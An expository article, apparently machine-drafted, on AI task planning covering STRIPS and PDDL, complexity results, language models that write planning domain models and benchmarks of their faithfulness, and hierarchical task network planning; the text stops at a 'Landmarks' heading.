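# Task planning and task decomposition for AI agents

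## What a plan is and what a planner must do

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing a course of action before carrying it out. A planner receives a description of the current situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and returns a sequence of actions that leads from the situation to the goal. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *What is Planning?*, add that a planner may instead confirm that no such sequence exists. They trace automated planning to the General Problem Solver of 1959, in which Herbert Simon, J. C. Shaw and Allen Newell separated knowledge of a problem from the method of solving it. Planning researchers still separate the two, aiming for one program that can both schedule a satellite's photographs and play a card game, given a description of each.

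More people are interested in planning now because of AI agents. An *agent* is a system that chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal. Today it is often a language model with tools, such as a command line, a browser or access to a database. An agent that follows a bad plan can delete files or send money to the wrong account.

### States, actions and goals

Suppose a company wants to move its customer database from server A to server B. Its agent has three actions. *Copy* requires the data to be on A and puts a copy on B. *Check* requires the data to be on both servers, compares the two copies, and marks B as checked. *Erase* requires B to be marked as checked and empties A. The goal is to have the data on B and nothing on A.

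A *state* is the set of facts that hold at one moment. Four facts are enough here: data on A, data on B, B checked, A empty. Any fact not in the state counts as false, so the initial state is {data on A}. An action's *preconditions* are the facts that must hold before it can run, and its *effects* are the facts it makes true or false. The *goal* is a set of facts that must hold at the end, here {data on B, A empty}. A *plan* is a sequence of actions meant to lead from the initial state to the goal.

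The usual way to write this down is called STRIPS, after the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, a program from around 1970. A STRIPS task consists of the possible facts, the actions, the initial state and the goal. Each action *a* has a set of preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it deletes, del(*a*). The action is *applicable* in a state *s* if *s* contains all of pre(*a*). Applying it gives the new state

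*s*′ = (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

In words: take away the deleted facts, put in the added ones, and leave everything else alone. Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPlan*, give the rule in that order, and the order matters when an action both deletes and adds the same fact, which then ends up true. The three database actions look like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Adds | Deletes |
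|---|---|---|---|
| copy | data on A | data on B | nothing |
| check | data on A, data on B | B checked | nothing |
| erase | B checked | A empty | data on A |

The plan ⟨copy, check, erase⟩ then produces these states:

| After | State |
|---|---|
| start | {data on A} |
| copy | {data on A, data on B} |
| check | {data on A, data on B, B checked} |
| erase | {data on B, B checked, A empty} |

Each action's preconditions are in the row above it, and the last row contains both goal facts, so the plan is *valid*. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) calls a plan *executable* if every action is applicable when its turn comes, and valid if it also ends in a goal state. ⟨copy, check⟩ is executable but does not reach the goal. ⟨copy, erase⟩ is not executable, because nothing has marked B as checked.

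On a real server, though, the erase command would run without the check. A planner enforces this precondition only because someone wrote it into the model as a precaution.

### From STRIPS to PDDL

The "leave everything else alone" part of the update rule was a real advance. An earlier system by Cordell Green treated the whole task as a theorem to prove, so it needed explicit axioms for everything that an action did *not* change. Each time a robot walked across a room, the program might have to prove that a box was still where it had been. Researchers call this the *frame problem*. *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970; published in 1971), which describes a problem solver for a robot that moved around rooms and pushed boxes, dealt with it by adopting the convention that each action lists the facts it adds and deletes, and all other facts carry over.

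The convention saves a lot of work, but whoever writes the lists must include every fact an action can change. Suppose the agent runs copy again after check. Copy's effects do not mention "B checked", so that fact stays true in the model even if the second copy is damaged.

Nilsson and Fikes also distinguished an *operator*, which the planner applies to its description of the world, from the *routine* that moves the robot. A planner works only with operators, so it can "erase" server A ten thousand times while searching for a plan without changing the real server. Problems arise when a routine's effects differ from those its operator describes.

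Comparing one planner with another required a shared notation, and a committee chaired by Drew McDermott produced one for the first planning competition, in June 1998. This was PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998), in *PDDL*, wanted it to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning which facts and actions exist and what the actions do. They deliberately left out advice about which action to use for which goal. A PDDL description has two parts. The *domain model* describes the actions, and the task supplies the objects, the initial state and the goal. Here is the database example:

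```
(define (domain migration)
  (:requirements :strips)
  (:constants A B)
  (:predicates (data-on ?s) (checked ?s) (empty ?s))
  (:action copy
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (data-on A)
    :effect (data-on B))
  (:action check
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (data-on A) (data-on B))
    :effect (checked B))
  (:action erase
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (checked B)
    :effect (and (empty A) (not (data-on A)))))

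(define (problem move-database)
  (:domain migration)
  (:init (data-on A))
  (:goal (and (data-on B) (empty A))))
```

PDDL writes a deletion as "not". Most domain models also use parameters, so that one *action schema* stands for many actions. *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, a set of lecture slides by Nau (2025), gives a schema for moving a robot from one loading dock to another. With one robot and three docks, the schema produces nine concrete actions, and only two of them are applicable when the robot is at the dock that connects to the others. PDDL has expanded since 1998 to cover numbers, durations and more, but most planners support only the STRIPS part or a small extension of it, according to the Australian National University's *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*.

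Five planners entered the 1998 International Planning Competition. Its results page lists 140 STRIPS problems in the opening round, including 52 that no planner solved. Many of the plans they found were 30 or 40 steps long, and some had more than 100 steps.

### The classical assumptions

The planner can predict each state in the trace above with certainty because classical planning assumes that it knows the initial state in full, that every action has exactly one outcome, and that only the agent's actions change the world. Nau also lists more technical assumptions, such as a finite number of states and no two actions at the same time. Real servers violate all the important assumptions.

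The assumption that the state is known can fail. Server A might also hold a table of unpaid invoices that nobody mentioned to the planner. Copy then transfers the customer data, check confirms that the data matches, and erase empties the server, deleting the invoices even though every action worked as specified. To avoid this, the agent would need an action that looks at what is on A, or a plan that is safe whatever A contains.

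Next, suppose that the copy step is unreliable and breaks off halfway in one run out of fifty. The state after copying is then uncertain, and a fixed sequence cannot include the instruction "if it broke off, copy again". The check step is meant to catch this failure. But if it passes a broken copy one time in a hundred, one migration in 5,000 ends with the agent erasing the only complete copy of the data.

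Customers also keep placing orders. An order that arrives on A between the check and the erase never reaches B, so it is lost even though every command succeeds and the log shows no errors.

Nau considers errors of prediction acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences. This is a sensible standard, and the three actions differ sharply under it. A failed copy wastes an hour, while a mistaken erase may be irreversible, so an error rate that is fine for copying can be intolerable for erasing.

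Some planners drop these assumptions and work with several possible outcomes or with incomplete knowledge of the state, which requires more computation.

### What counts as solving the task

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Neither property implies the other. A program that always answers "no plan found" is sound because it never returns an invalid plan, but it is useless because it never finds a valid one either. A program that prints every possible sequence of actions is complete but not sound, since it will eventually print a valid plan if one exists but will also print many invalid ones.

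Both properties are relative to the domain model. A sound planner can produce the plan that deletes the invoices, because its model doesn't include them.

A planner's soundness can be proved rather than tested. Pereira and colleagues built a planner in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and proved that every plan it returns is valid for the task. The proofs do not cover cases where the search concludes that a task has no solution, and the planner gives no certificate for that conclusion.

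*Satisficing* planning accepts any valid plan, while *optimal* planning requires one of minimum cost. The plan ⟨copy, copy, check, erase⟩ is valid, so a satisficing planner could return it even though the second copy is unnecessary. If every action costs the same, an optimal plan is one with the fewest actions. Otherwise, a plan with more actions may be better. For example, copying in three hours and then checking in one takes less time than a single combined action that takes ten hours.

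A simple planner can be sound and complete by listing all sequences of actions, shortest first, and testing each against the model. It can also establish that no plan exists, because a plan never needs to visit the same state twice. Four facts allow at most 2⁴ = 16 states, so if no sequence of up to 15 actions works, none will. With three actions, there are about 21.5 million such sequences, even though the task has only four reachable states and an obvious solution. Real planners search far more efficiently, but they face the same growth, since each additional fact doubles the number of possible states. Helmert and Röger put the number of reachable states at about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ for a Rubik's Cube and more than 10²⁰⁰ for some standard test problems.

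In *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, Bylander (1994) proved that deciding whether a STRIPS task has a plan is *PSPACE-complete*. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, however long the program runs. A method that was fast on every planning task, even in the worst case, could therefore be used to solve every other problem in PSPACE quickly, and hardly anyone expects such a method to exist.

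The part of the result about memory follows from a recursive search. To check whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another, a program can try every possible halfway state and check whether at most *N*/2 steps lead to it and at most *N*/2 lead from it to the end state. It checks each half in the same way. At any moment it has to store only about log *N* states, even if the plan is extremely long.

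Even the shortest plan can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem it solves. Suppose thirty facts are the digits of a binary counter, and each digit has an action that switches it on and switches all lower digits off, but only when the lower digits are all on. Going from all off to all on takes 2³⁰ − 1 actions, over a billion, though the problem's description fits on a page. Such long plans are possible because actions can delete facts. Bylander points out that if actions only ever made facts true, the shortest plan could not have more steps than there are facts.

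Few simplifications make planning easier. Bylander showed that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. For at most one of each, *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) still lists the exact complexity as unknown. Accepting any plan instead of an optimal one does not help in the worst case either, according to *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2025). Dropping the classical assumptions makes the problem harder. With uncertain outcomes and a fully visible state, it is EXP-complete, which means it provably requires exponential time. If the state is also partly hidden, it requires doubly exponential time.

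These results describe the worst case. Nau notes that typical tasks are often much easier, sometimes solvable in polynomial time. The database migration is trivial, and so are many long but repetitive jobs. The theorem implies that, unless P = PSPACE, no planner can be fast, sound and complete on every task.

### Plans, policies and two kinds of planner

A plan fixes all its actions in advance, whereas a *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state. A policy for the migration might be: if the data is only on A, copy; if both servers have it and B is unchecked, check; if B is checked and A still has data, erase; otherwise stop. The plan and the policy lead to the same actions as long as everything goes as predicted. If copy fails and the agent can see that it failed, an agent following the plan still moves on to check, while one following the policy copies again.

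A policy must cover states that a plan never visits, and it is only as good as the agent's view of the current state. Agents often cannot see the whole state, so Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define an online agent as a policy over its *history*, meaning everything it has done and observed so far.

A *classical planner* is a program that searches for a plan in a domain model whose actions are known and deterministic. It may be sound and complete in the senses above, and the same program works for any domain that someone can describe to it. Writing that description is the hard part. The planner can't use an action such as erase until someone has written down what it does, and *An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (2026) notes that defining such problems typically takes substantial expert knowledge and much manual labour.

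A *learned planner* is a trained model that produces actions or plans. It may be a neural network that acts as a policy, or a language model that reads "move the customer database to server B" and writes out the steps. It draws on regularities from its training, so it needs no hand-written domain model. However, its plan may be invalid, and its failure to find one is not evidence that none exists. A separate program, a *validator*, can check the plan step by step, but it needs a domain model, so using one brings back the work of writing that model.

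Language models can now produce correct plans, although for several years researchers doubted that they could plan at all. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro outperformed the best classical planners on standard competition tasks, and a validator confirmed every plan. It stayed competitive when the researchers replaced the meaningful names in the tasks with meaningless ones. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) recounts the early pessimism, including the 2024 argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues that language models could assist planning but lacked the internal world model to produce correct plans on their own.

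Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that the language models they tested solved fewer tasks when acting step by step than when writing a complete plan. They gave the models tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL model. The best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to write a complete plan, and 40% when it had to act step by step. In principle, acting step by step is no harder, since an agent with enough steps can read the task, work out the whole plan and then carry it out. The four models included the old and small Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the absolute scores probably understate what current systems can do, but age is less likely to explain the drop, because it appeared in every model. The agents changed the state far more often than they inspected it, and most of their failed runs ended with an action whose preconditions did not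 hold. When a task had no solution, the systems recognised this in fewer than one run in ten.

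## Describing the task to a planner

A classical planner needs a written domain model and task before it can search. People used to write all of this by hand, but language models now do a growing share of it. The planner has no other information about the servers, so if the description is wrong, the plan may be correct according to the description but fail on the real servers.

### Writing the model

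The modeller begins by choosing the facts, which must distinguish any two situations in which the agent should act differently. In the database migration, erasing server A is safe after a complete copy but loses data after one that stopped halfway. The fact "data on B" can't distinguish these cases, because the copy action makes it true in both, so the model also needs the fact "B checked". A finer model could have one fact for each table or file, but the planner would then have many more states to search.

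The description then gives the preconditions and effects of each action, followed by the goal, which has to include whatever people take for granted. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) reports a mild case of an incomplete goal in a dungeon game. Human assessors preferred plans in which the hero picks up a sword first, but the stated goal didn't require a sword, so the classical planner left that step out.

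A syntax checker then confirms that the files are well formed, for example that the model declares every fact it uses. Finally, the modeller runs the planner on small tasks with obvious answers, which together should use every action. *NL2Plan* (Gestrin, Kuhlmann and Seipp, 2024) had GPT-4 write a model for changing car tyres. The model wrongly required the agent to have a jack in hand before lowering the car, when lowering the car should have freed the jack. The easy task never involved lowering the car, so the mistake only mattered on a harder task.

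Some of the small tasks should have no solution. Modellers are more likely to skip these tasks, which catch the most dangerous kind of mistake.

### The missing precondition

Suppose the modeller describes erase the way the real command behaves, and forgets to require the check:

```
(:action erase
  :parameters ()
  :precondition ()
  :effect (and (empty A) (not (data-on A))))
```

The rest of the model stays the same. The shortest plan is now ⟨copy, erase⟩:

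| After | State |
|---|---|
| start | {data on A} |
| copy | {data on A, data on B} |
| erase | {data on B, A empty} |

Both goal facts hold at the end. The validator uses the same domain model as the planner, so it accepts the plan. The old plan with the check is still valid, but an optimal planner that weights every action equally has to return the shorter one.

With the failure rates assumed earlier, skipping the check raises the risk of data loss from one in 5,000 migrations to one in 50. Over a thousand migrations, that means about 20 lost databases, whereas running the check leaves roughly a one-in-five chance of losing any.

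The planner is still sound, because its plan is valid in the model it was given. A machine-checked proof of its soundness would also cover the plan ⟨copy, erase⟩. Huang and colleagues claim only "soundness w.r.t. schemas" for their system, because nothing guarantees that the action schemas match what the user wants.

Ordinary testing tends to overlook a missing precondition because removing a precondition from a STRIPS action never invalidates a plan. Every action in the plan can still run and leads to the same state, so solvable tasks remain solvable and plans that people have already approved still pass. Checking that tasks are solvable can therefore reveal an extra precondition, but not a missing one.

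Other tests do catch it. If the modeller deletes the check action and asks for a plan, the faulty model still yields ⟨copy, erase⟩, while the correct model has no plan. A program can also look for reachable states in which neither server has the data. In the faulty model, erasing first produces such a state. Another test uses *landmarks*, which are facts that every plan for a task must make true at some point. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model feedback based on known plans and landmarks. The known plan ⟨copy, check, erase⟩ would not expose the faulty model, but the landmark "B checked" would, since the faulty model has a plan that never makes it true. However, all of these tests need someone who knows that the check matters, and that person would probably have written the precondition in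 the first place.

Restoring the precondition fixes only this failure. Erasing A is also a mistake if B's disk is about to fail, if the customers' app can't log in to B, if a backup job is still reading from A, or if the name "A" now points to a different machine. The modeller could add a precondition to rule out each of these, but then the agent needs actions to establish each new fact, and those actions have preconditions of their own. Researchers call this lack of a natural end to the list the *qualification problem*.

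It resembles the frame problem, which STRIPS handled with the convention that unlisted facts don't change. STRIPS likewise assumes that nothing outside the listed preconditions prevents an action from working. Planning would be impossible without some such assumption, but it is sometimes false. It is therefore sensible to list preconditions most thoroughly for actions whose mistakes are irreversible, with a long list for erase and a short one for copy. Even a long list won't cover harms that nobody thought to model, such as the loss of the unpaid invoices on A, so a plan may need a separate safety check.

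### Translating English into PDDL

Language models are an obvious candidate for this work because they can handle both English and PDDL. The task file, which lists the objects, the initial state and the goal, is the easier half to write.

In *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a human expert supplied the domain model, GPT-4 translated the English description of the task into a file for the planner, and a classical planner found the plan. In the paper's first example, which involved five blocks, GPT-4 made up a fact called "empty" and left out that the bottom block was on the table. When given one worked example from the same domain, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

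Without that worked example, the system solved no tasks in any of the seven domains, which had 20 tasks each. With it, the system found optimal plans for 90% of the block-stacking tasks and 85% of the tasks about storing crates, but for none of the tasks about painting floor tiles. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, it solved at most 60% of the tasks in any domain, even counting plans that were longer than necessary.

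A planner exposes some translation errors. As *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, undeclared objects and missing initial facts can make a task invalid or unsolvable, and the planner then reports a failure. A wrong goal is harder to notice. If the translation swaps two blocks in the goal, the planner solves the wrong task and reports no error.

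*Planetarium* (2024) introduced a test that catches such cases by converting two task files into graphs and checking whether they represent the same planning task. GPT-4o got 24.8% right without worked examples. Translation has improved a good deal since then, at least for goals. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) gave six models goals that video game testers had written in informal English. All six got more than 92% right, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because translating a goal is a smaller job than writing a whole task file.

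Writing the domain model is harder, because the language model must work out what each action requires and what it changes. Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write one action at a time. Each prompt contained a description of the domain, a description of the action, and an initially empty list of the facts GPT-4 had defined so far. After the last action, GPT-4 went through all the actions again with the full list. The second pass helps because a language model may not account for a cupboard being closed until it has written the action for opening one.

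A validator caught basic syntax errors, and people caught factual ones, such as missing effects. The people didn't need to know PDDL, because GPT-4 translated its model back into English and turned their comments into corrections. GPT-4 wrote 41 actions in total, and the corrected models were used to solve 48 planning tasks. According to Huang and colleagues, an expert went through 59 rounds of corrections for a single domain.

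NL2Plan needs no expert and starts from a few sentences of ordinary English. GPT-4 lists the types of object, arranges them in a hierarchy, describes the actions in English, writes them in PDDL, and then writes the task. A classical planner then finds the plan. A validator checks the PDDL along the way, and a second copy of the language model comments on each step. Its comments covered about half of the actions, and roughly a fifth of the advice would have made the action worse.

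The system solved 10 of 15 tasks, while GPT-4 planning directly solved 2. In two of its five failures, the system reported that it had found no plan, which is much better than returning a bad one, as GPT-4 did whenever it failed. The test was small and not fully automatic. The researchers added missing actions by hand for the harder tasks in two domains, and three of the 15 tasks came with instructions on how to model them. The direct-planning score is also out of date, because the best language models can now compete with classical planners.

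Huang and colleagues instead generated many candidate domain models. If ten copies of a language model each write a version of five actions, mixing and matching gives 10⁵ = 100,000 possible domain models. In their experiments with ten copies, only 10.9% of 31,483 combinations let the planner find a plan. They then filtered the combinations with a neural network that scores how closely each action's PDDL matches its English description. This cut the number of combinations to 1,051 and raised the solvable share to 23%. The system ranked the resulting plans by the same scores. Four experts ranked these plans above those that a language model had written directly, and below plans from a hand-written reference model.

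Having many candidates helps show where the English is ambiguous. When people with no training in PDDL described a library, some candidates generated from their descriptions let the agent stack any two books, while others allowed only books of the same category. A user can choose between these. But the filter measures only how well an action fits its description, so if the description is "erase empties server A", an action without the check fits at least as well as the safe version.

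### Valid syntax, solvable tasks and faithful models

Researchers judge a generated model by three standards. It is *syntactically valid* if a planner can read it, *solvable* if a planner finds a plan with it, and *faithful* if it allows exactly the plans that the intended model allows. The faulty migration model is syntactically valid and solvable but not faithful. An even worse model could have a single action, "finish", with no preconditions and every goal fact as an effect. A planner could read this model and would solve every task in one step.

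Faithfulness is the hardest to measure. Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu, in *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, a 2026 conference paper, compared generated actions with reference versions. They used about 100 domains and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. The score for preconditions combines *precision*, the share of the generated preconditions that are in the reference, with *recall*, the share of the reference preconditions that the model generated:

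F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The study averages this over all actions, and a domain that doesn't parse scores zero. The models could write the whole domain at once, one action at a time, or one part of an action at a time, and they got up to three rounds of error messages from a syntax checker. The averages were:

| What the model writes at once | Parses before corrections | Parses after corrections | Preconditions, F1 | Effects, F1 |
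|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole domain | 32.4% | 87.0% | 57.1% | 60.8% |
| one action | 64.9% | 93.3% | 64.1% | 69.8% |
| one part of an action | 61.1% | 92.7% | 63.6% | 70.0% |

The F1 scores were measured after the corrections. Error messages nearly solve the syntax problem, but they leave many preconditions wrong. The faulty migration model, for example, has the right preconditions for copy and check but none for erase, so it scores (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 67%, on preconditions and 100% on effects. Those scores would beat every average in the table, even though plans made with the model can lose databases.

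Tantakoun and colleagues plausibly suggest that language models write worse preconditions than effects because English descriptions usually state what an action does and leave its requirements implicit. Asking another language model to look for missing preconditions didn't help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed the actions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written, it proposed edits to 81% of them, and the precondition score fell from 65.9% to 55.2%. Reviewing models often recommended removing preconditions that the action needed.

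F1 is a rough measure because harmless differences also lower it, and one wrong precondition can matter more than ten others. Comparing the plans that two models allow is more informative. *ALPSBench*, by Tantakoun, Garey and colleagues, does this with 24 new handwritten domains, because language models have probably seen the standard ones in training. Nine language models, released between 2023 and 2025, received a description of each domain and its facts and had to write the actions.

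The action descriptions had three levels of detail. In a firefighting domain, the least detailed description of one action gave only its name, "pickup-debris", and its parameters. The next level added that a firefighter lifts debris at a location. The most detailed also included the requirements that there be debris there and that the firefighter not already be carrying any.

For the 16 easy and medium domains, the researchers generated up to 100 plans per task with each version of a domain and tested them in the other version. They counted a generated domain as equivalent if all the plans worked in both directions. Most of the generated domains parsed, but with the barest descriptions the best model, GPT-5-mini, produced only 5 equivalent domains out of 16. That test is partly unfair, since nobody could infer every intended precondition from a name and a list of parameters. But even with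 the one-line summaries, GPT-5-mini produced only 4 equivalent domains when it wrote the actions one by one and could revise earlier ones.

The eight hard domains used PDDL features that the plan generator couldn't handle, so the researchers compared single plans on four tasks per domain. The best models agreed with the reference on 34.4% of the tasks. The most common fault across the nine models was generating a domain that was too permissive. The reference plan worked in the generated domain, but the generated plan, such as ⟨copy, erase⟩, didn't work in the reference domain.

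The same benchmark tests whether models can find a fault deliberately added to an action. Without worked examples, they identified the faulty fact 54.9% of the time when it was an extra one and 44.5% when it was a missing one. A tendency to under-report faults doesn't explain these scores, because on yes-or-no questions the models reported nonexistent faults almost four times as often as they missed real ones. Several of the nine models are small, and stronger ones have come out since, so current systems would probably do better on all of these tests.

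*LAPI(S)2*, a short paper by Musumeci, Drid and colleagues, provides some evidence from a newer model. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write domain models for seven well-known competition domains, and corrected them with feedback from a simulator of the true domain. Every plan passed the validator, but only 73% ran successfully in the simulator, and only 35% did for the crate-storage tasks. The paper also reports 0% for all the rival methods, even those that planned with the true domain. That looks more like a mismatch of names than bad planning, so the comparison is weak evidence. The gap between 100% and 73% is more believable, because both figures come from the same system.

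Running plans in a simulator also avoids the need to match a reference line by line. *PDDLCoder* (2026) includes a benchmark that works this way, so a model can choose its own facts as long as the resulting plans run. In such an environment, ⟨copy, erase⟩ would fail at the second step, but only if the environment's builder had included the check.

### What classical PDDL handles badly

Some tasks are awkward to describe even for a skilled modeller. *Planning in the LLM Era* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues) takes its examples from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps that agents operate through APIs. One task is to send a payment to all of the user's friends. PDDL can express "all", but only for the objects listed in the task file, and nobody can write that file until the agent has looked up the friends. A migration has the same problem if nobody knows which tables are on server A.

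The agent can get other information only by acting. Whether a payment can go through may depend on how the payment app responds to a request, so the planner can't determine in advance whether the action is applicable. In the migration model, check has a single effect, "B checked", which assumes that every copy passes. The real command may report a mismatch, and the plan has no branch for that.

Loops are a problem too. An app may return a list of transactions one page at a time, and the agent must keep requesting pages until none are left. A classical plan is a fixed sequence, so it would need to contain the right number of requests from the start.

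One workaround is for the agent to look up the friends first, put them in the task file and then call the planner. Another is for a programmer to hide the loop inside a single action, "fetch all pages", and write the loop in ordinary code. This keeps the domain model simple, but the planner and the validator then treat the code as one step that always works, so neither can find a bug inside it. Katz and colleagues think that such tasks often suit a different approach, in which the language model writes a whole program that can look things up, branch and repeat as it runs.

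## Breaking a goal into subtasks

Even when a planner has a perfect description of its task, the number of possible plans grows exponentially with the length of the plan. Splitting the goal into subtasks can greatly reduce how many it has to search. For example, if a job takes twelve steps and the agent has ten options at each step, there are 10¹² possible sequences. If the planner knows which states the plan should reach after the fourth and eighth steps, it can search each four-step stretch separately, which leaves at most 3 × 10⁴ = 30,000 sequences.

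Goals that consist of a single fact are also easier to reach than goals with several, because a planner must make all the facts in a goal true at once, and reaching one can undo another. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner proved that in many standard test domains, a planner can reach any single-fact goal in low polynomial time.

### The Sussman anomaly

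The standard example is the Sussman anomaly, named after Gerald Sussman, who described it in his doctoral research in the early 1970s. It has three blocks on a table, and the agent can move one block at a time, only if nothing is on top of it.

```
start          goal

                A
 C              B
 A   B          C
```

The goal contains two facts, A on B and B on C. If the agent achieves them one at a time, starting with A on B, it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again before it can pick up B and put it on C.

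Starting with B on C is even worse. The agent can do this in one move, but that puts A at the bottom of a stack of three, which the agent has to dismantle to reach A.

| Order of work | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B first | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C first | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| interleaved | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

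The shortest plan is to clear A, put B on C, and then put A on B. The first and last steps both serve the subgoal of getting A onto B, so a planner that completes one subgoal before starting the other can't find this plan, whichever subgoal it starts with.

In the blocks example, working on subgoals in a bad order only wastes moves. In the database migration, the goal facts are "data on B" and "A empty". If the domain model lacks the precondition that B must be checked before A is emptied, an agent that starts with "A empty" erases the only copy of the data and can no longer achieve "data on B".

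### Hierarchical task networks

People usually know a sensible way to split up a familiar job. *Hierarchical task network* (HTN) planning, which dates from the 1970s, lets them write this knowledge down. *Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) defined it precisely. A *primitive task* is an action that the agent can carry out directly. A *compound task*, such as delivering a package, must first be split into smaller tasks. A *method* is one way to split it, and a compound task can have several methods.

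The smaller tasks and the constraints on them form a *task network*. An *ordering constraint* requires one task to come before another. Tasks without such a constraint between them can run in either order, and the planner may interleave their actions. Other constraints require a fact to hold before, after or between certain tasks.

The planner repeatedly picks a compound task, picks a method for it, and replaces the task with the method's subtasks, which take its place in the order. Once only primitive tasks remain, the planner looks for an order that satisfies every constraint and lets every action run. If no such order exists, it goes back and tries another method.

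Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2025), in *ChatHTN*, use a package-delivery domain that shows the loop well. Trucks can drive only within a city, and planes can fly only between airports. Three methods are enough to send a package from an office in one city to a shop in another:

| Compound task | Method applies when | Subtasks, in order |
|---|---|---|
| deliver | package is at the office | truck to airport 1, plane to airport 2, truck to shop |
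| move by truck | a truck is with the package, and both places are in one city | load, drive, unload |
| move by plane | a plane is with the package, and both places are airports | load, fly, unload |

Because these subtasks are in a fixed order, the planner can work from left to right and apply each action to its model of the world as soon as it reaches it:

| Tasks still to do | What the planner does |
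|---|---|
| deliver | splits it into three legs |
| truck leg 1, plane leg, truck leg 2 | splits truck leg 1 |
| load, drive, unload, plane leg, truck leg 2 | applies three actions; package at airport 1 |
| plane leg, truck leg 2 | splits the plane leg |
| load, fly, unload, truck leg 2 | applies three actions; package at airport 2 |
| truck leg 2 | splits truck leg 2 |
| load, drive, unload | applies three actions; package at the shop |
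| none | returns the nine actions as the plan |

An HTN planner accepts only plans that it can derive from its methods, even if other sequences of actions would also reach the goal. Erol and colleagues give the example of an agent that wants to be in New York but has no driving licence. A STRIPS planner might send it to driving school. Someone who doesn't want this can write an HTN method for driving that applies only if the agent already has a licence.

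Restricting a planner to the methods it is given can protect against a faulty domain model. If the only method for migrating a database is copy, then check, then erase, the planner can't produce ⟨copy, erase⟩, even if the modeller forgot that erase requires a check. This protection fails if the person who writes the methods forgets the check too.

Methods can also describe tasks that can't be defined just by listing the facts that must be true at the end. A round trip to New York, for example, ends in the same state where it began, so a STRIPS planner can satisfy the goal with an empty plan.

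### Why no planner can solve every HTN task

A STRIPS planner can always finish in principle, because a plan never needs to repeat a state. An HTN plan may have to visit the same state many times, as the round trip shows. A method can also include the task it splits, so the task list can grow without limit. Erol and colleagues proved that HTN planning is *undecidable*, which means no program can determine, for every HTN task, whether it has a plan.

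Their proof uses *context-free grammars*, which are sets of rules for replacing symbols until only letters remain. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb produce the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. Methods work the same way, with compound tasks as the symbols and primitive tasks as the letters. Computer scientists already knew that no program can determine, for every pair of grammars, whether the two produce any string in common.

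Erol and colleagues turned this question into a planning task. The agent must complete two compound tasks, one for each grammar, and may interleave their actions. When the first grammar produces a letter, the agent puts it in a slot that holds only one letter, and when the second grammar produces a letter, the agent must take the same letter out of the slot. The actions therefore alternate, and the two strings must match letter by letter. A plan exists exactly when the grammars have a string in common, so a program that could always tell whether a plan exists would also solve the impossible grammar problem.

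A planner that tries all decompositions in turn, shortest first, will eventually find a plan if there is one. If there isn't, it may run forever, and the user has no general way to tell whether to keep waiting.

Tang and Bercher (2026), in *Symmetries and Other Variations of “End-Recursive” HTN Problems*, identify interleaving as the main cause of the undecidability. Restrictions that limit interleaving or recursion make the problem decidable again. For tasks without variables, the main results are:

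| Restriction | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| none | undecidable |
| no task can lead back to itself | decidable |
| all tasks in every network have a fixed order | takes at most exponential time |
| each network has at most one compound task, which comes last | PSPACE-complete, like STRIPS |
| only primitive tasks, in any order | NP-complete |
| only primitive tasks, in a fixed order | takes polynomial time |

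If each method has at most one compound task, and it comes last, the problem stays PSPACE-complete even when the initial task network can have any form. It also stays PSPACE-complete if methods may put primitive tasks both before and after their one compound task, as long as the initial network has that form too. Tang and Bercher proved that combining these less restricted methods with an unrestricted initial network makes the problem undecidable, even if the agent starts with just two unordered compound tasks.

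In practice, people often fix the order of all tasks. *Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Meneguzzi, Buchweitz and colleagues, 2026) notes that this is the main setting in the HTN track of the International Planning Competition. However, a fixed order can make plans less efficient. If the agent must finish delivering one package before it starts on the next, and the only method for the plane leg is load, fly, unload, the plane makes a separate flight for each package.

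### Landmarks

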